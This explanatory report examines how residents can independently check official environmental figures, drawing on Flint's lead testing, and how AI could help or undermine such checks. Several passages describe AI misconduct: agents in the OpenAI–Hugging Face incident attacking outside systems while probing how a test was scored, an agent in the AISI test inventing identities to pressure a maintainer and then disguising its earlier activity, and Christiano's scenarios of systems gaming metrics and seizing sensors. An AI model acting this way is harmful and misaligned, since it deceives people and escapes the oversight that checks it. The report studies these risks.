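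Still, following the model would have sent the crews elsewhere. Between January and August 2018, they dug at 1,220 homes in the Second Ward and found lead at 46, but dug at only 163 in the Fifth Ward and found it at 156. Webb and colleagues show that in the precinct where crews dug most that year, the model had predicted hazardous lines at 14% of homes, and the crews found almost none. It had predicted 93% in another precinct, where nobody dug. The researchers were defending their own model, and its creators later founded BlueConduit, a company that sells such predictions. But they did not choose where AECOM dug or decide what its crews found.

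After a legal challenge by NRDC, the city returned to the model in 2019. The success rate rose back to 70%, according to the researchers' figures in MLive's *Flint replaces more lead pipes using predictive model, researchers say*. Eric Schwartz, one of the model's creators, told Michigan Public (2019) that he supported the mayor's plan to check every line but that the model could help the city reach the lead pipes sooner.

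AECOM's project manager, Alan Wong, doubted that residents would trust a computer's prediction that their pipes were safe. Flint eventually dug at almost every address, so the 18,950 households there with copper lines know what they have from a physical inspection.

### When a prediction replaces an inspection

Flint used its model to decide where to dig first, but other water suppliers may use one to avoid digging. American water systems have to update their inventories of service lines by 1 November 2027, and most have until the end of 2037 to identify every line of unknown material. In its draft fact sheet, *Service Line Inventories* (2026), EPA encouraged them to use AI and other predictive models if their state approves, and it kept this advice in the final version that August (EPA, 2026). At least 34 states accept such methods, according to Water Finance & Management's *From Inventory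 to Action*.

The simplest method in the draft, which needs no AI, is for a supplier to inspect a random sample of its unknown lines. If none of the sampled lines contains lead, the supplier may classify the rest as non-lead. Suppose 30 of a town's 3,000 unknown lines are lead. A random sample of 60 would miss all 30 about 54% of the time, and the town would then list all 3,000 as non-lead.

EPA requires another check when a classification does not rest on installation records or on someone seeing the pipe at two points. In the agency's example, a small supplier inspects 20% of its lines. This would find at least one lead line about 89% of the time if ten were lead, but 20% of the time if only one was. Suppliers that finish their modelling before the deadline can ask the state to accept their earlier inspections instead, if those were at least as strict.

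A wrong label can also distort the official lead figure, because suppliers must now use the inventory to choose which homes to test (EPA, 2024). If a model labels a lead line as copper, that home drops out of the high-risk part of the sampling pool. In samples from volunteers' homes in Flint in August 2015, Pieper and colleagues found a median of 2.4 parts per billion of lead in the first litre where the line was copper, 7.6 where it was lead and 6.3 where the material was unknown. The median for homes with unknown lines was thus closer to that for lead lines than for copper. If a model classified many homes like these as non-lead, the official figure could fall without any change in the water.

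A model's overall accuracy may hide this problem. If 5% of a town's lines are lead, a model that classifies every line as non-lead is right 95% of the time. Its recall, the share of lead lines it finds, is zero. EPA's researchers therefore need more than one measure, and EPA (2025) lists recall among those they use.

### An illustration: an outlier rule and Flint's 71 results

Software that cleans data often flags values far from the rest as possible errors. The following hypothetical example applies a common rule of this kind to Flint's official results from the first half of 2015. No utility is known to have used the rule on its lead results.

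The rule starts with the quartiles, the values a quarter and three quarters of the way up the ordered list. In the 71 results that SAS lists, these are 2 and 7 parts per billion, so the gap between them, called the interquartile range, is 5. The rule treats as an outlier anything more than one and a half times that range above the upper quartile:

7 + (1.5 × 5) = 14.5 parts per billion

Eight readings exceed 14.5: 18, 20, 21, 22, 29, 43, 43 and 104. Deleting them leaves 63 samples, and 63 times 0.9 is 56.7, so the 90th percentile is the 57th value.

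| Results used | Samples | 90th percentile (parts per billion) |
|---|---|---|
| All results | 71 | 18 |
| Without the two that the state excluded | 69 | 11 |
| Without the eight that the rule deletes | 63 | 8 |

The rule also has a lower limit, 2 − 7.5 = −5.5, but a lead reading cannot be negative, so on these data the rule can delete only high readings. Its upper limit is just under the action level of 15, so none of the remaining samples could put the city over that level.

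If the results followed a bell curve, the rule would flag about one in 140 of them. It flags one in nine of Flint's results because most taps there had little lead and a few had a lot. The official test is meant to find out how many taps have that much lead.

A programmer could add such a rule without meaning to deceive anyone. Andrew Ekstrom, who teaches statistics in Flint and used to work as a water-quality chemist, said in a comment on SAS's analysis that chemistry textbooks teach a similar test. He added that, as a student, he would have had to remove at least one of Flint's results or fail the assignment.

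The Lead and Copper Rule forbids such a filter, but someone would have to notice it. Reporters could learn of the original exclusions because officials had discussed particular samples, whereas an automatic filter might leave only a line of code. If the same filter had ordered second tests instead of deleting results, someone would have gone back to the eight taps with the most lead.

### Plain errors and misplaced trust

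Plain error is the best-documented way that AI could damage official information. In January 2026 the National Weather Service's office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast for part of Idaho with two nonexistent towns, "Orangeotild" and "Whata Bod", on the map. According to Mellen's *'Whata Bod'*, the agency told the *Washington Post* that a local office had used AI to make the base map. Staff deleted the post two days after it went up, on the day the newspaper asked about it.

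A wrong number is harder to spot than an invented town, which anyone who knows the area can recognise as false. The International Monetary Fund's *StatGPT* (Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on official statistics and found that they often gave "dangerously 'reasonable' but incorrect figures". In one test, according to Conversable Economist's *StatGPT* (2026), the researchers asked ten times in the same conversation for a table of the G7 countries' growth rates from the Fund's own publication. A British experiment, MRS's *Inaccuracies of generative AI based search tools for extracting data*, had a similar result. Every answer sounded plausible and authoritative, but few were right.

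These tests involved general chatbots answering economics questions, and newer models may do better. Tebrake and colleagues propose a safer design in which the AI system turns the user's question into a database query and the official database supplies the number. In the summer of 2015, such a system would have correctly given a Flint resident the official figure of 11 parts per billion, but the figure itself was inaccurate.

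There is less evidence that staff rely on AI output too readily. Someone at the weather service posted the map without checking its place names, but that person may have been in a hurry, since hundreds of employees had left the service over the previous year. Claire Wardle, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, told the *Post* that people who aren't trained to check for invented details will not realise they are making a mistake. Bridget Dooling, a law professor quoted in National Law Review, thinks keeping a "human in the loop" falls well short of what agencies owe the public.

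Officials can also trust a good model too little. Flint ignored accurate predictions in 2018, so some households kept their lead pipes longer. Officials can avoid trusting a model too much or too little only if they keep comparing its output with what people find on site, as the researchers did with each round of digging.

### Systems tuned to produce a good number

A supplier could get a flattering figure without changing any readings if it tried ten ways of cleaning its data and kept the one that produced the fewest violations. Choosing a method for that reason would be indefensible even if each method were defensible on its own. An AI system could make the same choice automatically if its developers rewarded it for reducing reported violations. A system trained on officials' past decisions could also learn to exclude high readings if those officials had excluded them.

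Nobody appears to have documented a public body tuning an AI system in this way to improve an environmental figure, but the incentive exists. Volkswagen programmed its cars to pass a laboratory test, and some water systems reported suspiciously many lead values exactly at federal thresholds.

Even the success rate of Flint's pipe search can be tuned this way. Jared Webb, one of the model's creators, says in BlueConduit's *How Artificial Intelligence Improves Efforts to Find and Replace Lead Service Lines* that it is "sadly easy" to get a high rate by digging only where good records already show lead. If a city with 1,000 lead lines digs at 100 such homes and finds lead at 90, it can report a 90% success rate while 910 lead lines remain in the ground.

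### Could an AI system conceal a problem on purpose?

Some researchers worry that more capable AI systems might corrupt the measurements people use to judge them. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that developers can more easily train a system to improve something measurable than to achieve what people actually want. For example, reducing reported crime is easier to measure than preventing crime. A powerful system trying to reduce reported crime might hide police failures or suppress complaints. Christiano also suggested that training could produce systems that seek influence and behave well only while doing so helps them gain it.

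In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), Christiano imagined companies and governments letting AI systems run factories and defences, while people judge the systems by sensors and reports. When a result looks good but turns out badly, people correct the training and add more sensors. For a while, this makes failures rarer. Eventually the systems gain control of the sensors too, so everything looks fine to people when it is not. Christiano wrote that the problem in this story is harder, and the outcome worse, than he expects.

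*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and customers. It warns that, even without any deception, institutions would have less reason to respond to people if AI systems took over most of this work. They would also have fewer employees who could refuse to go along with a harmful policy. Such an employee mattered in Flint, where Miguel Del Toral of EPA wrote a memo warning that the city was not protecting its pipes. An automated system in his job might have had no reason to write it.

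Some researchers doubt that these scenarios are likely. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat deception by AI systems as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release. They expect organisations to adopt AI slowly enough to keep control through familiar methods such as audits. On the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected to Kulveit and colleagues' argument. He thinks gradual disempowerment is implausible if developers can easily make each AI system do what its user intends, because people could then ask their own systems to look after their interests.

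Much of this disagreement is about whether people would notice a problem in time and still be able to correct it. Audits are a good answer to Christiano's story only if the auditors have evidence the audited system cannot alter. Greenblatt's objection depends on developers solving a technical problem that Christiano's stories assume they have not solved. Neither side has a case in which an AI system deliberately falsified an official environmental figure.

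A security breach in July 2026 is a limited parallel. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, disclosed on 16 July that someone had attacked its systems. On 20 July OpenAI concluded that the attackers were probably its own AI agents, which it had been running in a cybersecurity test, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and judged that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

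Hugging Face was defending its own computers, not checking a published figure, and OpenAI had published no reassuring measurement for it to contradict. But the public learned of the attack from Hugging Face four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

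## What would independent human sensing need in order to keep working?

Hugging Face did not need OpenAI to tell it about the July attack, because the attack had reached its own computers. Residents who check an official figure on water, air or soil need the same separation from the people and systems that produce it. The cases so far suggest eight requirements, and most projects met some of them and lacked others:

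| Requirement | A case that met it | A case that lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical access | Flint: residents filled bottles at their own taps | Sulphur: residents could measure the town's air but not the gas in the plants' chimneys |
| Sites chosen without the official system | Diesel cars: engineers drove on ordinary roads | China: volunteers knew only what the factories' official monitors had recorded |
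| Separate instruments and laboratory | Flint: Virginia Tech analysed the water | Hong Kong: the laboratory depended on government authorisation |
| Published raw data and methods | Flint: Virginia Tech released the individual results | Fukushima: Safecast released its readings but documented its calibration poorly |
| A baseline from before the crisis | Fukushima: a priest had measured radiation since 2007 | Flint: the volunteers had no tap samples from before the switch |
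| Trusted local organisers | Flint: LeeAnne Walters's team handed out the kits | Beijing: a foreign government ran the monitor |
| Money from elsewhere | Flint in 2015: a science agency and the university paid | Flint later: EPA helped to pay for further rounds |
| A route to someone who can act | Diesel cars: regulators could refuse to certify new models | Sulphur: the state opened no investigation |

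These cases are evidence that each requirement mattered at least once, but they do not show that every project needs all eight. In Hong Kong, for example, officials confirmed the lead contamination even though the laboratory depended on them for its authorisation. Nobody appears to have documented an outside test that failed because AI systems handled the official data, so most claims about how AI affects these requirements are inferences.

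### Access, sites and instruments

People can sample their own tap water without permission, but at a factory or treatment plant they depend on the owner or an inspector for access. AI could make these places harder to check even if no one forbids access, because a supplier that relies on remote sensors and predictions sends fewer people out to look. Some of the most useful evidence in Flint came from visits, including Miguel Del Toral's inspection of Walters's house. Access is also of limited use if people are not allowed to report what they find, as with Louisiana's restrictions on community air data.

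Outside testers should choose some of their sites without relying on official data. If a model wrongly labels a street's lead service lines as copper in a water supplier's inventory, the supplier will leave that street out of its sampling pool. A residents' group that uses the same inventory to find high-risk homes will leave it out too, and the two tests will agree because both missed the same street. The group can use the inventory to choose some homes, but it should choose others at random from a plain list of addresses.

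Instruments can share mistakes in the same way. A manufacturer might use machine learning to correct a cheap air sensor's readings, training the software to match nearby official monitors. If those monitors read 20% too low, the corrected sensor will too, or nearly so. A resident who compares the two will find that they agree closely and may take this as confirmation.

A sensor that uses official data to correct its readings can repeat the errors in that data. To avoid this, the sensor has to save the uncorrected reading, and someone has to check a few devices against a physical standard that doesn't depend on anyone's software, such as water with a known amount of lead or a radioactive source of known strength. Using a different brand of sensor is a weaker safeguard, since both manufacturers may have trained their corrections on the same official data.

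### How many samples are enough?

Suppose that 10% of the homes in a town have a hidden problem and that residents test 30 homes chosen at random. Each home has a 90% chance of being free of the problem, so the chance that all 30 are free of it is 0.9^30, or about 4%. The residents will therefore find at least one affected home with a probability of 96%. In general, if a share p of sites has the problem and people test n of them,

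chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The chance falls quickly when the problem is rare:

| Share of sites with the problem | Chance that 30 samples find one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 29 |
| 5% | 79% | 59 |
| 1% | 26% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 3% | 2,995 |

The last column is approximately three divided by the share, so a share of 0.01 gives 300. A group of neighbours can therefore look for a common problem with a few dozen bottles, but would need a project the size of Flint's to have a good chance of finding one that affects one home in a hundred.

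The formula assumes that the test always detects the problem. In the Lebanese village, the university found sewage bacteria in four samples, and volunteers found them in only one of those four. If a test misses three in four contaminated samples, a problem at 10% of sites is as hard to find as a problem at 2.5% of sites would be with a perfect test. Thirty samples would then have about a 53% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance would require 119 samples.

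The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If a test gives a false alarm at one clean site in 100, testing 30 clean sites will produce at least one false alarm 26% of the time. A single positive result justifies a second test at that site, but estimating how many other sites are affected takes a larger sample.

### When the sites are known in advance

The calculation fails if someone knows which sites the residents will test and treats them differently. Suppose 100 of a town's 1,000 homes have high lead, and the supplier learns a week early which 30 homes will be tested. It flushes the pipes or fits filters at any of the 30 that need it. The residents will find no high lead, however good their laboratory is, while about 97 homes still have the problem. Testing 300 homes would not help if the supplier knew those addresses too, because it could treat them the same way.

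Partial knowledge of the addresses weakens the test nearly as much. If the supplier can guess 25 of the 30, only the other five homes are a real test, and five random homes have a 41% chance of including at least one with the problem.

Volkswagen's software exploited the predictability of the laboratory test by recognising its fixed driving pattern. An AI system might recognise much less obvious patterns. Volunteers who publish the time and position of every reading also reveal their habits, which software could use to predict where the next readings will come from. No official body is known to have done this.

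A group can protect itself by drawing addresses at random after the supplier has finished its round of testing, and by telling nobody outside the group until the bottles are full. But organisers then have to approach strangers at short notice, and many will refuse. If people with clear water refuse more often, self-selection will bias the sample again.

Returning to the same homes helps measure change but makes the sites easy to predict. Virginia Tech resampled the same homes in Flint and dropped households that missed the second round. Pieper and colleagues report that the number of homes fell from 268 in August 2015 to 150 two years later. A group could instead keep half of its homes each round and draw the other half afresh.

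### Records that nobody can quietly change

Publishing individual results, as Virginia Tech and Safecast did, will matter more if people get information from chatbots or automatic summaries that draw mainly on official pages. These can leave out an outside survey without anyone deciding to hide it, and a reader who suspects an omission can check only if the survey is still online.

The data is safest when several organisations hold copies, including at least one that neither the officials nor the residents control. The group can also publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short string of characters that a standard program computes from its contents. Changing one reading from 18 to 11 would produce a different string. If a local newspaper printed the original string on the day the results came out, anyone could check years later whether the file had changed. A matching fingerprint does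 not show that the original readings were right.

Outsiders also need to record what they exclude. Virginia Tech reasonably left out samples from homes that were not on Flint's water system, and it disclosed that it had done so. A group that uses software to remove unlikely values should keep the removed readings in the file, with a reason for each. Otherwise it could make the same mistake as an official system that deletes every high result.

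Old readings are also the only way to tell whether something has changed. In Flint, monthly sludge records later filled in part of the missing baseline. If an agency recalculates its past figures each time it updates a model, outsiders will need a copy of the original figures. Somebody also has to take measurements when nothing seems to be wrong, but few people do.

### Getting households to test their wells in Iowa

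About 23 million American households drink from private wells. No supplier tests this water, so residents often have no official figure to check. *Millions of people across the US use well water* (Lade, 2024) describes an experiment in rural Iowa aimed at getting more of these households to test for nitrate, which enters groundwater from fertiliser, manure and sewage. High nitrate levels can stop a baby's blood from carrying enough oxygen.

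Lists of private wells are hard to find, so Gabriel Lade, an economist, and his colleagues used maps to find more than 22,000 addresses to survey in 14 Iowa counties with nitrate problems. Just over 8,100 of the households that replied used private wells. Only 9% had tested their water in the past year, although Iowa offers free tests. About 40% drank unfiltered well water that they had not tested that year. Yet 77% rated their water "good" or "great", and people were more likely to see nitrate as a problem for Iowa than for their own area.

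The researchers then sent a random half of the households a nitrate test strip, information about the risks, and contact details for the state's free testing programme. In a second survey, the results were:

| | No mailing | Mailing |
|---|---|---|
| Reported testing their water | 24% | Over 40% |
| Reported using the free state programme | 10% | 13% |

Because the mailing went to randomly chosen households, it very probably caused the difference. It cost about $5 per household, less than the roughly $13 that households said they would pay on average. That works out to about $31 for each additional household that tested its water (5 ÷ 0.16) and about $167 for each additional household that used the free programme (5 ÷ 0.03). The second figure is more relevant for finding other contaminants, because the strip detects only nitrate.

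These results are self-reported. People who received a free strip may have been embarrassed to admit they hadn't used it, so the true effect on testing could be smaller. The mailing also did not make households more likely to filter their water or avoid it. The journal article, *Improving Private Well Testing Programs* (2024), likewise found little measurable effect on anything but testing. Some households may have found that their water needed no filter, but Lade could not tell whether the mailing had reduced anyone's exposure.

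The experiment is the best evidence here that ordinary people will test more if someone makes it easy. In *Reaching and Improving Iowa's Private Wells* (2024), Lade explains that annual testing is not at the front of people's minds, and that unsafe water can look, taste and smell fine. An AI assistant could make this worse by telling a householder that water in her county is generally good, which gives her one less reason to test her own well. The same assistant could remind her to test every spring, and no study appears to have compared the two effects.

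### Organisers, money and someone who can act

In Flint, residents returned 92% of the first kits without payment, which Pieper and colleagues credit to the local team's work. From the second round onwards, the university offered $20 for each set of samples. Even so, only 68% of kits came back in March 2016, but the return rate then stayed above 90%. Those later rates are somewhat inflated because households that had missed the March round no longer received kits.

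Money can influence a project without changing a measurement, as the later dispute over Flint's funding showed. With AI, the support may come as free software. For example, a residents' group might measure noise and exhaust around a data centre and analyse its readings with a free tool from the company that owns the site. The company could end the project by withdrawing the tool, and the group might hesitate to criticise the company. A group with a small budget can avoid this by choosing methods it could continue by hand or with ordinary spreadsheets, though it would work more slowly.

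People who do their own testing need a way to reach someone who can act on the results, which the householders Lade describes often lacked. A family that finds nitrate in its well usually has to pay for the remedy. In southeastern Minnesota, state agencies offer free tests and have given filtration systems to a few households with badly contaminated wells, but Lade notes that they began doing so only after environmental groups petitioned EPA.

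Automated messages could block this route. In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air-quality agency rejected a proposal to phase out gas-powered appliances after receiving more than 20,000 public comments opposing it. Most items before the agency attract fewer than ten comments, according to Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by GovTech, found that CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered campaign platform, had generated the opposing comments.

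When the agency's staff contacted a sample of the supposed senders of the 20,000 messages, at least three said that they had not written or did not know about the message, according to CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate* (2026). Software that helps real people write to an agency is not fraud, and three responses are too few to show how many of the messages were false. The account also comes from campaigners who want a criminal investigation. An official who has had this experience may still trust later letters from real residents less. Outside testers could guard against that by agreeing beforehand on a named official, a method and a date for a reply, as Flint's residents did before Susan Masten's test.

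### Invented participants and altered evidence

A citizen-science project that takes readings through a website has to decide whether each one comes from a real person. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, tested how well an AI system could pass for a person in surveys. He built a program that gave a language model a fictional age, education, income and home state, along with a memory of its earlier answers. The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of the questions researchers use to catch bots and careless people.

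One question asked humans to type the number 17 and AI systems to type the first digits of pi. The program typed 17 every time. It was less convincing on American state capitals, naming about 75% correctly, which Westwood considers too good for a typical person. But a researcher would have to be looking for that sort of clue to notice it.

The fact that a program can do this does not show that many do. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a later study of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies. Fewer than 1% seemed to contain text that no human had written. At a thirteenth company, Amazon Mechanical Turk, around 16% of 400 responses did, but those looked more like the work of old-fashioned scripts than of chatbots. The survey company Prolific paid for the study and made the detection tool. Westwood objects that outsiders cannot verify the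 result because Prolific has not let them use the tool.

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about Westwood, because he has not released his code. They also argue that answering one survey is much easier than maintaining a false identity for months on a platform that monitors for unusual behaviour. Two of the five researchers have worked for or advised Prolific. Human fraud may be the larger problem for now. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes people who buy and sell worker accounts to fill in surveys for money.

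None of these studies looked at environmental readings, so applying their findings to volunteers is inference. A local group has no budget to monitor accounts, but it also offers fraudsters little money. The greater risk is that someone with a stake in the result submits false readings. If Flint's residents had entered their results on a website, adding 168 invented low readings to the first 252 would have cut the share above the action level from 17% to 10%. Invented high readings could do as much harm, because officials could use them to dismiss the real ones.

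Flint's residents sent in bottles of water instead of reporting their own measurements. A person can still fill a bottle from the wrong tap, but faking 168 bottles takes much more work than faking 168 entries on a form.

Volunteers can also spoil evidence by accident. Researchers writing in *Nature Ecology & Evolution* have found several hundred suspect photographs in collections of wildlife sightings, The Next Web reports. Some were entirely made up. More often, a birdwatcher had used an AI tool to sharpen a blurred picture, and the tool had rebuilt the bird without the markings that identify its species. AI editing could also spoil a photograph of a test strip, where the result is a slight difference in colour. Scientists have asked birdwatchers to limit their use of AI when editing pictures, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI-altered images on birdwatching forums are putting research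 at risk*. Water-testing groups could ask for the unedited photograph or the strip itself.

### Pressure on the people who run a project

Volunteers who decide which readings to accept may become targets themselves. The closest documented parallel comes from software. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, set AI agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network. The agents had internet access and no step-by-step instructions. In 10 of 122 runs, they acted against real people and organisations outside the test.

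In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer still refused. AISI found no resulting harm but said that in several cases human vigilance had only narrowly prevented it.

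AISI also cautioned that it had switched off safeguards that ordinary users cannot remove, that some of the tasks were wrongly set up and seemed impossible to the agent, and that it is unclear how far the agent understood that the people were real. The agent had been told neither to deceive anyone nor to avoid doing so. The incident is evidence that an AI agent can put pressure on a volunteer through false identities, but not that anyone has used one against people who test water.

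Honest argument could also discourage volunteers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the main ones, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and stood to win up to £1,000. In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much for charity as professional canvassers.

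The AI's advantage seems to come from the quantity of text it produces. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The experiments did not examine whether people would test a tap or believe a reading. But a resident who raises a concern with an agency's chatbot may also receive far more reassurance than she can check, and the reassurance may be correct. Unlike Hackenburg's participants, she can settle some questions by testing her water.

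### Meeting in person, keeping duplicates and repeating tests

The most direct way to guard against false identities is to meet the participants. An organiser who hands over a kit on a doorstep knows that the home exists and that somebody lives there. Conversation in person also takes place at human speed. Hackenburg and colleagues found that limiting AI to human speed removed its advantage in writing, but they did not test face-to-face conversation.

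However, visiting 300 homes for half an hour each would take one person 150 hours, or almost four working weeks. Iowa's $5 mailing reached thousands of scattered households that no team of volunteers could have visited at that price. Visits also leave out people who are rarely at home or who don't want a neighbour to know about their water. Andrew Gordon, who led the Prolific study, told Retraction Watch that a return to purely in-person interviews would be "extremely regressive", because such samples are typically less diverse. His employer sells the alternative, but the loss of diversity is still a real drawback.

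Duplicate samples guard against a careless or dishonest laboratory. The laboratory should divide the water sample, analyse one half and give the other to an organisation that neither side controls. When testing for lead, it should first add acid and wait for the particles to dissolve, because otherwise a flake of rust may end up in only one half.

If someone has falsified 30 of 300 results, a second laboratory that analyses 30 of the stored halves of the samples, chosen at random after the first results have come out, has about a 96% chance of including at least one of the false ones. Checking 30 adds a tenth to the cost of analysis, whereas checking all 300 would double it. This only works if the samples can be stored. Acidified water keeps for months, but a sample for bacteria has to reach the laboratory within about a day, and a cloud of gas has gone by the time anyone doubts the first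 reading.

Repeating a test protects well against random errors. If a kit gives a false alarm once in 100 tests and the errors are unrelated, it will give two in a row only once in 10,000. But the errors may be related, because the same minerals in the water can interfere with the kit each time. A low second result also does not mean that a high first one was wrong, because lead can vary as widely from bottle to bottle as it did in Walters's water.

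### AI that finds unreported sewage spills

AI can also make outside testers much more effective. In England, the companies that run sewage works report their own spills to the regulator, the Environment Agency. In 2018 members of the public reported over 400 sewage pollution incidents, which suggests that the official record depended on people happening to notice spills. In *Detection of untreated sewage discharges to watercourses using machine learning* (2021), Hammond, Suttie and colleagues looked for spills that nobody had reported.

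When heavy rain brings in more sewage than a works can treat, the excess goes into storm tanks. If the tanks fill up, untreated sewage flows into the river, which a permit allows in exceptional rain. The amount of treated water leaving the works normally rises in the morning and evening, when people use the most water. During a spill, this daily curve becomes flatter. Hammond and colleagues used that difference in several steps:

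1. They used information requests to obtain flow readings taken every 15 minutes at two works over 11 years, and the recorded start and end times of spills for the last part of that period.
2. They labelled 917 days with spill records as "spill" days, with at least three hours of spilling, or "normal" days.
3. They trained 20 versions of a pattern-recognition program on these days and chose the best one for each works.
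4. They applied the chosen programs to 7,160 earlier days for which the company had reported no spills.

Given one spill day and one normal day at random, the programs correctly identified the spill day at least 96% of the time. They flagged 926 of the 7,160 days, or 13%, as likely spills. Some of these were probably false alarms. In a separate test on 87 new days at one works, the program's results matched the spill monitor's 93% of the time. Even if the programs had wrongly flagged 7% of the earlier days, that would account for about 500 of the 926. Alarms at the works, which the programs had not used, supported 455 of the flagged days.

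Permits allow some spills, but only once a works is treating sewage at a set rate. At the smaller works, over half of the individual spills in the monitored period began when the flow of treated water was below 80% of that rate. None of the spills at the larger works began that far below it. Hammond and colleagues concluded that both works had probably broken their permits at some time between 2009 and 2020.

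AI supplied information about 2009 that volunteers could not, because they could not go back to sample the river. But the method depends heavily on the company, which owned the flow meters, recorded the spills used to train the programs, and released the data because the law required it to. In spring 2020, the meter at the smaller works showed almost no flow for more than half of the time, and those readings were useless. At the larger works, one type of alarm agreed with the other instruments no more often than expected by chance. If the company's monitors had consistently missed a certain kind of spill, the programs would have learned to classify days with such spills as normal.

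The study therefore had independent analysis and publication but not independent sites or instruments. A residents' group could add these by running the program on current data and sampling the river on some of the days it flags and a few it does not. The samples from unflagged days are needed to find out what the program misses. Volunteers might also stop walking along the river once they think a program is monitoring it, though no one appears to have measured whether this happens.

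### What people cannot sample

Residents can test tap water, soil, food and street air because the problem reaches places they are allowed to enter. Many important official figures describe things that residents cannot sample, such as how many bad loans a bank holds, why a utility's software deleted a reading, or what an AI company's unreleased model did overnight.

Outsiders can sometimes measure the effects of a hidden process, such as the effect of Volkswagen's software on its cars' exhaust, but most activity inside software or finance has no effects that they can measure.

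Checks there depend on people with access, such as auditors, inspectors and employees who are willing to speak. AISI discovered its agents' behaviour because its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems. It then read the records of every run. No member of the public could have done either. The maintainer and a stranger who opened the suspicious code in a sealed environment each saw only a small part of the agents' behaviour.

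If AI systems ever gained control of official sensors, as in the story Paul Christiano imagined, residents with sample bottles and Geiger counters could still contradict a false figure on lead or radiation, but they would have no comparable way to check one on a bank's reserves.
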